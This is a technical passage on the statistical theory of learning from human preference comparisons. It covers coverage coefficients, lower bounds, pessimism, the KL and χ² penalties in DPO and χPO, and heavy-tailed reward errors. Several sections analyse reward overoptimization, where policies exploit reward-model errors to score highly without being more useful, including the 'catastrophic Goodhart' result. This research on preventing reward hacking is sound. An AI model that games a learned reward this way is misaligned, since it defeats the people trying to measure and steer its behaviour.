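The constant $c$ doesn't depend on the problem, and $\log\mathcal N$ measures how rich the reward class is. The factor $\kappa$ is the reciprocal of the sigmoid's smallest slope over the possible reward differences. It corresponds to $1/\gamma$ in the linear case and converts errors in predicted preferences into errors in reward.

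The remaining factor, $C_r$, is the coverage or concentrability coefficient. For a candidate $r$, let

$$\Delta_r(\tau,\tau') = \big[r^\star(\tau) - r^\star(\tau')\big] - \big[r(\tau) - r(\tau')\big]$$

be its error on the reward difference between two trajectories. Then

$$C_r = \max\left\{0,\; \sup_{r\in\mathcal G} \frac{\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi_{\mathrm{tar}},\,\tau'\sim\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\Delta_r(\tau,\tau')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mu_0,\,\tau'\sim\mu_1}\big[\Delta_r(\tau,\tau')^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

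The denominator is the typical error of $r$ on pairs like those in the dataset. The numerator is the amount by which $r$ undervalues the target policy relative to the reference. The coefficient is therefore large if some candidate $r$ has a small error on such pairs but badly undervalues the target.

As in the linear proof, the loss is at most the amount by which the worst-case reward undervalues the target. Because that reward is in the confidence set, it predicts the kinds of comparison in the data almost as well as $r^\star$ does. Its mean squared error on the reward differences in those comparisons is therefore at most of order $\kappa^2\log(\mathcal N/\delta)/n$. Multiplying the square root of this error by $C_r$ gives the bound. With linear rewards, the bound matches that of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors.

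If the target policy is the reference, the numerator of $C_r$ is zero for every candidate reward, so $C_r = 0$ and the theorem reduces to $J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The reference scores zero, as it does with the linear estimator, so the learned policy scores at least zero if some available policy reproduces the reference. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend setting $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to $\mu_0$ or $\mu_1$, which makes the learned policy at least as good as the behavior in the data. This holds for any number of comparisons, although with very few the algorithm may do no better than return the reference policy. Estimating the reference's average reward from the recorded trajectories adds an error of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$.

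So far we have assumed that the learner knows how the world responds to each action, which is usually not true in tasks such as robotics. When the learner doesn't know this, Zhan and colleagues build a second confidence set, for the transition probabilities at each step, and take the minimum over both sets. This adds a term of order $H r_{\max} C_P\sqrt{\log(H\mathcal N_P/\delta)/n}$ to the bound, where $\mathcal N_P$ measures how rich the class of transition models is and $C_P$ measures how well the data cover the states and actions that the target policy visits. The learner only has to model the transitions one step at a time, even though the reward may depend on the whole trajectory.

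### Density ratios and features

Nobody can compute $C_r$ in practice, because its formula contains the true reward. Simpler coefficients bound it from above. The most common is a density ratio, which states how much more often the target policy produces a trajectory than the data do:

$$C_{\mathrm{tr}} = \max_\tau \frac{d^{\pi_{\mathrm{tar}}}(\tau)}{\mu_0(\tau)},$$

where $d^{\pi}(\tau)$ is the probability of $\tau$ under policy $\pi$. If $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}} = \mu_1$, then $C_r \le \sqrt{C_{\mathrm{tr}}}$, so the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows at most in proportion to $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$.

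If the reference policy produced the data, best-of-16 sampling from it has a density ratio of at most 16 with any reward model, because the chance that a particular response appears among 16 samples is at most 16 times its probability under the reference policy. The ratio can be far larger for other policies. It is a million for a policy that always gives an answer the reference policy gives once in a million tries.

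*A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) distinguishes single-policy coverage, which bounds the density ratio for one policy, from all-policy coverage, which bounds it for every policy. All-policy coverage is unrealistic for language models. If there are $M$ possible responses, some response has probability at most $1/M$ in the data, and the policy that always returns it has a ratio of at least $M$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token responses.

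Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, ask whether overoptimization occurs because the data lack the necessary information or because algorithms use it poorly. Guarantees for greedy algorithms typically require the data to cover all policies, while guarantees for pessimistic algorithms require them to cover only the policy the algorithm is meant to match. If the data cover a good policy but not every policy, they contain the necessary information, and a better algorithm can use it. If they cover no good policy, pessimism can keep the learner close to the best covered policy, but nothing guarantees further improvement.

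Huang and colleagues replace the maximum ratio with the average ratio under the target policy, $\mathbb E_{\pi}[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$, which never exceeds the maximum. Suppose a policy samples from the reference policy 99 percent of the time and otherwise gives an answer that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference. Its maximum ratio is about 10,000, but its average ratio is only about 101.

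Density ratios don't account for generalization. In Zhu and colleagues' four-response example, response $a_4$ never appears in the data, so its density ratio is infinite, but its feature-based coefficient is almost 1. Che defines feature coverage as a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the data. For comparisons, the corresponding matrix is $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$, which uses feature differences. If its smallest eigenvalue is well above zero, the judged comparisons include feature differences in every direction, which is enough to cover every policy when rewards are linear.

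Even this requirement is hard to meet in high dimensions. If no feature difference is longer than 1, the smallest of $d$ eigenvalues can't exceed $1/d$. With 4,096 features spread as evenly as possible, a policy whose average features differ from the reference's by 1 would still have a coefficient of 64. The usefulness of feature coefficients also depends on how well the features represent the reward, whereas the density-ratio bound holds for any reward class.

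### Covering the steps without covering the whole

In ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the learner sees a reward after each step, the usual measure is the per-step coefficient

$$C_{\mathrm{st}} = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d_h^{\pi_{\mathrm{tar}}}(s,a)}{\mu_{0,h}(s,a)},$$

which compares how often the target policy and the data take action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. It can be far smaller than $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$. Suppose that at each of ten steps the data policy chooses left or right by a coin flip, while the target always goes left. At every step the target goes left twice as often as the data do, so $C_{\mathrm{st}}=2$. But only one recorded trajectory in $2^{10}$ goes left all the way, so $C_{\mathrm{tr}} = 1{,}024$. Since the number of comparisons in FREEHAND's guarantee can grow in proportion to $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$, the difference could mean 512 times as many.

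Zhan and colleagues state the general version as $C_{\mathrm{tr}} = C^H$ for $C_{\mathrm{st}} = C$. (The example in their proof has an even wider gap, because the target's trajectory never occurs in the data and $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is infinite.)

Their Theorem 2 shows that per-step coverage is not enough in general for any algorithm, even if the total reward is just a sum of step rewards. For any $C>1$ and $H\ge 2$, there are problems with $C_{\mathrm{st}}\le C$ on which every method loses at least a constant times $\min\{C-1,\,1\}$, no matter how many comparisons it has. For $C=2$, only the last two steps of the construction matter. One possible reward function gives 1 for each left move, and the other gives 1 for each right move.

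| Last two moves | Share of the data | Total if left earns 1 | Total if right earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, right | half | 1 | 1 |
| right, left | half | 1 | 1 |
| left, left | none | 2 | 0 |
| right, right | none | 0 | 2 |

Each move occurs in half the data at each step, so per-step coverage is 2. But every recorded trajectory has a total reward of exactly 1 under both reward functions, so either trajectory in a comparison is equally likely to be preferred. Any policy's totals under the two reward functions add up to 2, so under one of them it falls at least 1 short of the best total. Exact scores for whole trajectories wouldn't help, since they would all be 1. To tell the reward functions apart, the learner would have to see the reward for a single step.

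Theorem 3 shows that dependence on $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$ itself is unavoidable when the reward can be any function of the trajectory. On some problems with $C_{\mathrm{tr}}\le C$, every method loses at least a constant times

$$\min\Big\{C-1,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{C-1}{n}}\Big\}.$$

In the construction for $C\ge2$, one trajectory makes up $1/C$ of the data and is either slightly better or slightly worse than the alternative. The learner has too few comparisons involving it to tell which. FREEHAND's guarantee nearly matches this bound in both $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$ and $n$ once $n$ is large.

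A newer result narrows the gap between steps and trajectories. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that per-step coverage does suffice for trajectory comparisons if rewards add up over steps and a single Markov policy produced the data. A Markov policy chooses each action from the current state alone. The central inequality, for any per-step error $g$, is

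$$\Big(\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} g(s_h,a_h)\Big]\Big)^2 \;\le\; H\,C_{\mathrm{st}}(\pi)\;\, \mathbb E_{\mu}\Big[\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} g(s_h,a_h)\Big)^2\Big],$$

where $\mu$ is the data policy. In the ten-step example the factor on the right is 20 in place of 1,024. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie introduced the first inequality of this type in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025).

This is compatible with Theorem 2, because no Markov policy could have produced the data in the table. The last move is always the opposite of the one before, and the single state does not record that earlier move. If the data policy flipped a separate coin at each step, a quarter of the trajectories would be left-left and a quarter right-right, and comparing the two would soon reveal the true reward function. Errors at different steps can cancel in every recorded trajectory only if the moves are coordinated.

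How the data were collected can matter in ordinary offline learning too. Che describes a setting where the data cover every policy and the function class contains every policy's value function. Learning there is tractable if the data are complete trajectories from a policy, but can be intractable if they are separate transitions drawn from an arbitrary distribution.

The new result helps less for language models than for tasks where many histories lead to the same state, as when a robot can reach the same position by many routes. If the actions are tokens, the state is the entire text so far, and any model that writes one token at a time is a Markov policy. But only one text leads to each state, so the per-step density ratio at the last token equals the density ratio of the whole response, and $C_{\mathrm{st}}$ is no smaller than $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$.

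The guarantees still require more data when labels cover whole trajectories rather than single steps. When each trajectory comes with a numerical score, Ren and Xie prove that the number needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy grows as $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ at constant per-step coverage, compared with a known lower limit of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ when there is a reward at each step. Their guarantee for comparisons has the same leading dependence on $H$, multiplied by constants for the preference model. It also assumes that the learner's class of value functions can represent the result of each step of the learner's calculations.

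Per-step coverage may not be enough if the reward isn't a sum over steps. Suppose a trajectory succeeds only if every step is right, as with a mathematical proof. Ren and Xie construct problems with per-step coverage of at most 2 in which the expected loss stays at or above 1/8 until the learner has more than $2^{H-2}$ labeled trajectories. That is 256 for ten steps and about 268 million for thirty. Nearly all recorded attempts fail, and a failure gives almost no indication of which step went wrong.

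Another way around the problem is to ask people about single actions. Zhan and colleagues analyze comparisons between two actions in the same state, assuming that people judge each action by the total reward that would follow if the system behaved optimally afterward. Their algorithm estimates each action's advantage, which is its value minus that of the best action, and picks the action with the highest estimate, without any pessimism. The proof assumes that the best action rarely beats another by a small margin in the states that the optimal policy visits. The probability of a positive margin smaller than $\alpha$ must be at most $(\alpha/\alpha_0)^\beta$. The loss then shrinks as $n^{-\beta/(\beta+2)}$, which is $1/\sqrt n$ for $\beta=2$ and $1/n$ if there is a fixed minimum gap. The greedy choice is safe because the coverage condition is strict about actions. Data that include the states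 that the optimal policy visits, and every action available in them, are enough to meet it. But the bound on the loss also grows with the number of actions, which is large when the actions are the tokens in a language model's vocabulary.

### A floor for every offline method

All these guarantees are about particular algorithms, and one might hope that a cleverer use of the same comparisons would need less coverage. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove a limit for any offline method. Their setting has one prompt and $d$ responses, and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The learner has to recover a target policy $\pi^\star$, the one that maximizes true reward minus a KL penalty, from $n$ comparisons of responses that a base policy produced. For the hardest target in their construction, every estimator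 $\hat\pi$ has

$$\mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\star\,\|\,\hat\pi)\big] \;\ge\; c\,\min\Big\{\frac{C}{n},\ \frac{1}{d^2}\Big\}.$$

Their relative coefficient $C$ is based on the smallest factor by which the base policy's feature covariance must be multiplied to be at least as large as the target's in every direction. $C$ is the largest such factor over base policies within a distance $R$ of the target. The factor never exceeds the maximum density ratio and may be much smaller. But in this construction $C$ grows as $e^R$, because the base policy hardly ever produces some of the responses that the target needs. If another model wrote the responses, that model's coverage matters instead.

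The bound implies that pessimism can't recover the target from data that barely cover it. It doesn't imply that a pessimistic policy must lose reward at this rate, because matching an entire distribution is a stricter goal than earning nearly as much reward. The limit comes from keeping the dataset fixed. Kim and colleagues show that a learner that repeatedly collects comparisons of its own latest responses needs a total of order $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons to reduce the parameter error to $\varepsilon$, while the offline learner needs order $C/\varepsilon^2$. Leaving constants aside, reaching an error of 0.01 takes $4.6\,C$ comparisons for the learner that keeps collecting data and $10{,}000\,C$ for the offline learner. Each batch must still be large enough to improve the policy that produces the next one, and the required size depends on coverage.

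### What else the proofs assume

Coverage is the condition that theorists discuss most, but FREEHAND's guarantee rests on several others:

- The reward class contains the true reward. If it does not, the confidence set misses $r^\star$, as the ellipsoid can when the fixed features are inadequate. A larger class makes this failure less likely, but it also raises $\log\mathcal N$ and can raise $C_r$, since more candidates can agree with the data and disagree about the target.
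- The preference model is correct. The learner knows the function that turns reward differences into choice probabilities, usually the sigmoid, and one reward function accounts for everyone's choices.
- The pairs are independent draws from fixed distributions. Many judgments by the same few annotators, or many responses to the same prompt, would carry less information than their number suggests.
- Rewards lie in a known, bounded range.
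- The learner can solve the max-min problem exactly. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that this is computationally hard in general.

The bounded range matters because $\kappa$ grows exponentially with it. For the sigmoid, $\kappa = 2 + e^{r_{\max}} + e^{-r_{\max}}$, and the number of comparisons in Theorem 1 grows as $\kappa^2$.

| Reward range | Win rate of the best response over the worst | $\kappa$ | $\kappa^2$ |
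|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 26 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 22 | 490 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 22,600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 485 million |

This happens because lopsided comparisons carry little information. If one response beats another nearly every time, it is hard to tell whether the reward difference is 5 or 7. Huang and colleagues call the exponential factor intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model, which seems right, but its square is probably an artifact of the proof. Suppose people have compared two good responses only with a bad one whose reward is 5 lower. Measuring either difference with a standard error of 1 takes $1/(p(1-p))$ comparisons, where $p$ is the win rate. This is about 150, which is $\kappa$ rather than $\kappa^2$. The sharper analyses that shrink the linear confidence set by a factor of $\sqrt\kappa$ imply the same scaling.

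Four direct comparisons between two responses of equal quality would give the same standard error. A dataset that compares good responses with each other therefore supports much tighter bounds than one that compares them with obvious failures. In long tasks, the total reward may grow with the number of steps $H$, in which case $\kappa$ grows exponentially in $H$. Comparisons of single actions can avoid this because their version of $\kappa$ depends on the range of advantages, which may stay small.

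The assumption about the preference model is harder to relax. Bradley-Terry preferences are always transitive, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Real preferences may not be transitive, in which case no single reward function describes them. Huang and colleagues consider general preference models, in which each pair of responses can have any win rate. The natural goal is then a minimax winner, a policy whose win rate against its strongest opponent is as high as possible.

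Single-policy coverage is not enough for this goal. A small example shows why. Suppose the reference policy returns A or B with equal probability and never returns C, and the win rates follow one of two models:

| Pair | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 50% | 50% |
| A against C | 75% | 0% |
| B against C | 0% | 75% |

Under the first model, A is a minimax winner, since no response beats it more than half the time. Under the second, B is. The data cover both with a density ratio of 2, but every comparison is between A and B, and the outcome is a coin flip under either model. Under Bradley-Terry, a tie between A and B would mean that they do equally well against C, but here it gives no information about C. The best hedge returns each of the three responses a third of the time, and under either model some response still beats this mixture 58 percent of the time.

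Huang and colleagues' Theorem 7.1 shows that covering a minimax winner is not enough for general preferences. In their construction, the learner knows that one of two preference models is correct, and the data cover a minimax winner with a density ratio of at most 2. Every algorithm still has an expected duality gap of at least 1/8 under at least one of the models, no matter how many comparisons the data contain. The strongest challenger to the policy it returns then wins at least 53 percent of the time on average. To certify that a policy has no strong challenger, the data must include the challengers too. Huang and colleagues do obtain a guarantee for general preferences under a condition between single-policy and all-policy coverage, which requires the data to cover, for any policy that the learner might return, some challenger nearly as strong as the strongest one.

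## Is explicit pessimism needed, or is staying close to the reference policy enough?

Language model developers rarely compute a confidence set. They usually rely on the KL penalty to keep the policy near the reference policy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this penalty already acts as a form of pessimism. If that pessimism is sufficient, an explicit margin for uncertainty would add little.

The suggestion is a natural one. The KL-penalized objective is the average, over the policy's own responses, of

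$$\hat r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty. The subtracted term grows as the policy makes a response more common than it was under the reference policy. If the reference policy produced the compared responses, those it rarely gives are also those that people rarely judged, so the penalty falls on roughly the right ones. It also limits how far the policy can go. The policy that maximizes the objective is

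$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. If rewards span a range $R$, no response becomes more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as it was before.

Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak. It increases with the uncertainty it is supposed to offset, but much more slowly.

### How far a reward model's accuracy carries over

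Let $\Delta(y,y')$ be the learned reward's error on the difference between two responses, and let $\varepsilon$ be its root-mean-square value when both responses come from the reference policy. With enough comparisons of such responses, $\varepsilon$ is small. What matters after training is the error on responses from the new policy $\pi$. Leaving out the prompt,

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}|\Delta(y,y')| = \mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}|\Delta(y,y')|\Big] \le \sqrt{C^\pi}\;\varepsilon .$$

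The equality reweights the reference policy's responses to match the new policy's, and the inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz. The coefficient $C^\pi$ is the average density ratio from the previous section, $\mathbb E_\pi[\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]$. It equals $1 + 2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-1\Big)^2\Big]$$

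is the χ²-divergence (chi-squared divergence). This divergence therefore limits how much a reward model's error can grow when the policy changes.

The KL divergence gives no comparable limit. Take a policy that always returns the same response:

| Probability of that response under the reference policy | KL divergence | Possible growth in error, $\sqrt{C^\pi}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
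| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 32 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 | 31,600 |

From the second row to the last, the KL divergence triples while the possible error grows a thousandfold. An error confined to that one response comes within a factor of 1.5 of the limit, so the limit is realistic. By Jensen's inequality, $C^\pi$ is at least $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ for every policy, so a penalty proportional to the KL divergence grows at most logarithmically in $C^\pi$.

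A χ² penalty, by contrast, produces a lower confidence bound. For any $\beta>0$,

$$\sqrt{C^\pi}\,\varepsilon \;\le\; \beta C^\pi + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}.$$

The left side is the maximum amount by which the learned reward can overrate $\pi$ relative to the reference policy. Subtracting the right side from the learned reward therefore gives a valid lower bound for every policy at once. The last term is the same for every policy, so choosing the policy with the highest lower bound is equivalent to maximizing the learned reward minus $\beta C^\pi$.

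This bound can be far more cautious than necessary because it doesn't account for generalization. In Zhu and colleagues' four-response example, a χ² penalty would rule out $a_4$, although the data support a good estimate of its reward. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some other algorithms have guarantees with tighter, structure-dependent coverage coefficients, which their own technique doesn't seem able to match.

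### From DPO to χPO

Huang and colleagues apply a χ² penalty by modifying direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. One could also train a reward model and then run reinforcement learning with the penalty.

DPO starts from the formula for the best KL-penalized policy. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

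$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Every policy with the same possible responses as the reference is thus the best KL-penalized policy for some reward function, which we can read off from its probabilities. The $Z(x)$ term is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels. Substituting the rest into the likelihood of the recorded choices gives the DPO objective,

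$$\sum_{i=1}^n \log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}\Big),$$

which the developer maximizes over the weights of the language model. The result is the same as fitting a reward model by maximum likelihood and then finding the best KL-penalized policy for it, provided that the policies and reward functions under consideration correspond to each other. DPO therefore has the same weakness as the KL penalty.

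The same derivation works for other penalties of the form $\beta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[f(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})]$ with $f$ convex. At the best policy, raising any response's probability slightly must bring the same net gain, which gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta f'\Big(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big) + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

For the KL divergence, $f(z) = z\log z$ and $f'(z) = \log z + 1$, which gives DPO. For the χ²-divergence, $f(z) = \frac12(z-1)^2$ and $f'(z) = z-1$. This derivative is finite at $z=0$, so the best policy may give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the equation can fail for those responses.

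Huang and colleagues get around this by adding the two penalties together. The derivative of the sum is

$$\phi(z) = z + \log z,$$

which goes to minus infinity at zero and so keeps every probability positive. Their algorithm, χ²-preference optimization (χPO), is DPO with $\phi$ in place of the logarithm. It also clips the difference inside the sigmoid to a fixed range. The KL part is only there to make the derivation valid, and any positive weight on it gives the same guarantee.

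The extra $z$ makes a large difference for responses that the reference policy rarely gives. Suppose $R/\beta = 10$. Under the KL penalty, a response with the top reward can become up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as under the reference policy. Under the mixed penalty, Huang and colleagues bound this ratio by $1 + R/\beta = 11$, up to constants. (The exact limit, found by solving $z + \log z = 11$, is 8.8.) A one-in-a-million response with an overestimated reward could reach a probability of 2 percent under the KL penalty, but less than one in 100,000 under the mixed penalty.

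A developer could get the same limit from the KL penalty by raising $\beta$ to about $R/2.2$, but this also makes the policy less responsive to well-estimated rewards. If two responses are equally common under the reference policy and one is better by a tenth of the reward range, the KL-penalized policy returns the better one 55 percent of the time. The policy trained with the mixed penalty, with the same 8.8-fold limit, returns it 62 percent of the time.

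### An example with four responses

Huang and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with a single prompt and a dataset of $n$ comparisons. The reference policy gives a decent response $a_0$ half the time, each of two rare responses $a_1$ and $a_2$ with probability $1/(2n)$, and a bad response $a_3$ otherwise. The learner knows that $a_0$ is worth 0.5, $a_3$ is worth 0, and one of the rare responses is worth 1 and the other 0. With probability about 14 percent, neither rare response appears in the data, so the learner can't tell from the comparisons which one is good. Suppose this happens and the fitted reward is higher for $a_2$, although $a_1$ is the good one.

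No algorithm can be expected to find $a_1$ from such data, but it should do about as well as always returning $a_0$. For $n=1{,}000$, the two penalties lead to these policies:

| $\beta$ | KL: probability of $a_2$ | KL: loss relative to $a_0$ | Mixed: probability of $a_2$ | Mixed: loss relative to $a_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | 0.04 | 0.2% | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.07 | 0.3% | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.48 | 0.5% | 0.003 |
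| 0.01 | 100% | 0.50 | 2.4% | 0.01 |

With the largest $\beta$, both policies stay so close to the reference that they still return the bad $a_3$ fairly often. Lowering $\beta$ fixes this, but under the KL penalty the policy soon moves almost entirely to $a_2$. At $\beta = 0.05$ it returns $a_0$ only 4 percent of the time, down from 50 percent, although the data contain plenty of evidence that $a_0$ is decent. Huang and colleagues connect this to others' observation that the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses fall during DPO training.

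In this small problem, choosing $\beta$ well reduces the KL penalty's loss to 0.03 at best, when $\beta$ is about 0.145. That is still ten times the loss of the mixed penalty at 0.05. Huang and colleagues also give a more elaborate construction in which DPO fails for every choice of $\beta$.

### What χPO guarantees

Theorem 3.1 bounds the loss in plain reward, with no penalty subtracted. It assumes that the class $\Pi$ of candidate policies contains the best policy under the mixed penalty, and that the reward differences implied by any candidate are at most $V$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every target policy $\pi^\star$ at once,

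$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; c\left[V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^\star}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \beta\, C^{\pi^\star} + \frac{V^2 e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta\, n}\right],$$

where $c$ is a constant. The middle term is the price of penalizing the target policy, and the last is what remains of the overestimation after the penalty. When $\beta$ balances the two, only the first term matters. This is single-policy coverage, the kind of guarantee that FREEHAND achieves with a confidence set, but χPO needs no confidence set and costs about as much to run as DPO.

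However, the right $\beta$ depends on how well the data cover the target, which the developer doesn't know. Setting $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ without this knowledge replaces $\sqrt{C^{\pi^\star}}$ with $C^{\pi^\star}$ in the bound. Huang and colleagues write that it is unclear how to find the best $\beta$ from data.

The experiments compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. Both methods started from a fine-tuned version of Pythia, an open language model, with 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o then judged how often the resulting summaries beat a baseline. The win rates below are averages over three runs, with standard errors. An epoch is one pass through the data.

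| $\beta$ | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

The two methods are statistically tied in the first row, which is a standard setting for DPO. DPO deteriorates with longer training and collapses when $\beta$ is ten times smaller, while χPO stays near or above 50 percent throughout. But comparing the methods at equal $\beta$ favors χPO, since its penalty is stronger at any given value and its policies stay much closer to the reference. Their best results differ by less than one percentage point. The experiment is therefore good evidence that χPO is less sensitive to poorly chosen settings, but only weak evidence that it gives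 better summaries than well-tuned DPO. It also covers just one small model and one task.

### When reward errors have heavy tails

The comparison so far has assumed that rewards are bounded. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, drop this assumption and write the learned reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is now the true utility of a response and $X$ is the error. The effect of a KL penalty then depends on how often extreme errors occur.

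A distribution has heavy tails if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward of the reference policy's responses is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. Such a policy can give responses with reward above $t$ a total probability of about $c/t$ and otherwise behave like the reference. This raises the average reward by at least about $c$. The KL divergence is roughly $c/t$ times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability of those responses increases, and with heavy tails that product goes to zero as $t$ grows.

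If the reward under the reference policy exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ for $t\ge1$, another policy can raise the average reward by 10 with a KL divergence from the reference of about 0.0002. It can do this by raising the probability of a reward above a million to 7 in a million. If the reward under the reference policy is instead exponentially distributed with mean 1, the same gain requires a KL divergence of at least 7.6.

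If the heavy tail comes from the error and not from true utility, such a policy can earn very high learned reward while being no more useful than the reference. This is the "catastrophic Goodhart" of the title, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Laidlaw and colleagues had proposed penalizing changes in the states a policy visits, because a KL penalty on its actions can be ineffective. Kwa and colleagues' result applies to a KL penalty on either states or actions.

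A χ² penalty is harder to evade in this way. By Cauchy-Schwarz, a policy whose average reward is $m$ above the reference's has a χ²-divergence of at least $m^2/(2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward under the reference policy. In the example with tail $t^{-3}$, the variance is 0.75, so a gain of 10 requires a χ²-divergence of at least 67. This protection disappears if the tail is heavy enough to make the variance infinite.

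Kwa and colleagues also prove a result that favors the KL penalty. If the error and the true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the best KL-penalized policy reaches arbitrarily high utility as $\beta$ goes to zero. Independence is a strong condition and, as they acknowledge, probably fails in practice.

They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 outputs of the chat model Llama 2 were roughly normal. On random strings of tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring strings but found none worth exploiting under a KL penalty. Using the best string 1 percent of the time would add 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

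These reward models therefore seem to be light-tailed, and bounding the reward would prevent the problem even if they were not. A heavy tail means only that bad low-KL policies exist, and training might not find them. Still, the theorem rules out a general argument that a small KL divergence makes a policy safe from reward errors.

### Results that do without pessimism

Other theorists have found that a greedy learner with a KL penalty does provably well. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, analyze the policy that maximizes KL-penalized reward under the maximum likelihood estimate, with no margin subtracted. For rewards between 0 and 1 and Bradley-Terry preferences, it comes within $\epsilon$ of the best policy once the number of comparisons reaches

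$$n \;\ge\; \frac{6}{\beta}\, e^{2/\beta+1}\; C_0\,\frac{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{\epsilon}.$$

Here $\mathcal N$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and $C_0$ measures how well the data cover pairs of responses from the reference policy. $C_0$ is about 1 if that policy produced the data. The number of comparisons needed grows as $1/\epsilon$, rather than $1/\epsilon^2$ as in the guarantees from earlier sections.

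The theorem does not contradict Huang and colleagues, for two reasons. First, the loss $\epsilon$ refers to KL-penalized reward. This objective is curved, so near its maximum an error in the learned reward causes a loss proportional to the square of the error, which accounts for the faster rate. Second, the proof uses the fact that no candidate policy makes a response more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference does. The penalty thus guarantees coverage of all candidates, but the factor in front of $C_0\log(\mathcal N/\delta)/\epsilon$ grows exponentially with $1/\beta$. It is about 120 at $\beta = 1$, 1.8 million at $\beta = 0.2$ and 79 billion at $\beta = 0.1$.

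Wu and colleagues simulated only the online version of their algorithm, with six actions and $\beta = 1$. Its total loss was slightly higher than that of optimistic algorithms and grew at a similar rate. They did not simulate the greedy policy with fixed data or a weak penalty.

They prove a similar result for general preferences, where Huang and colleagues had shown that covering a minimax winner is not enough. The difference again comes from the objective, because in the KL-penalized game the challenger is also penalized for departing from the reference policy and can't use responses that the reference never gives. The data therefore cover every challenger to some degree, but the number of comparisons needed grows as fast as $e^{8/\beta}$ when the penalty weakens.

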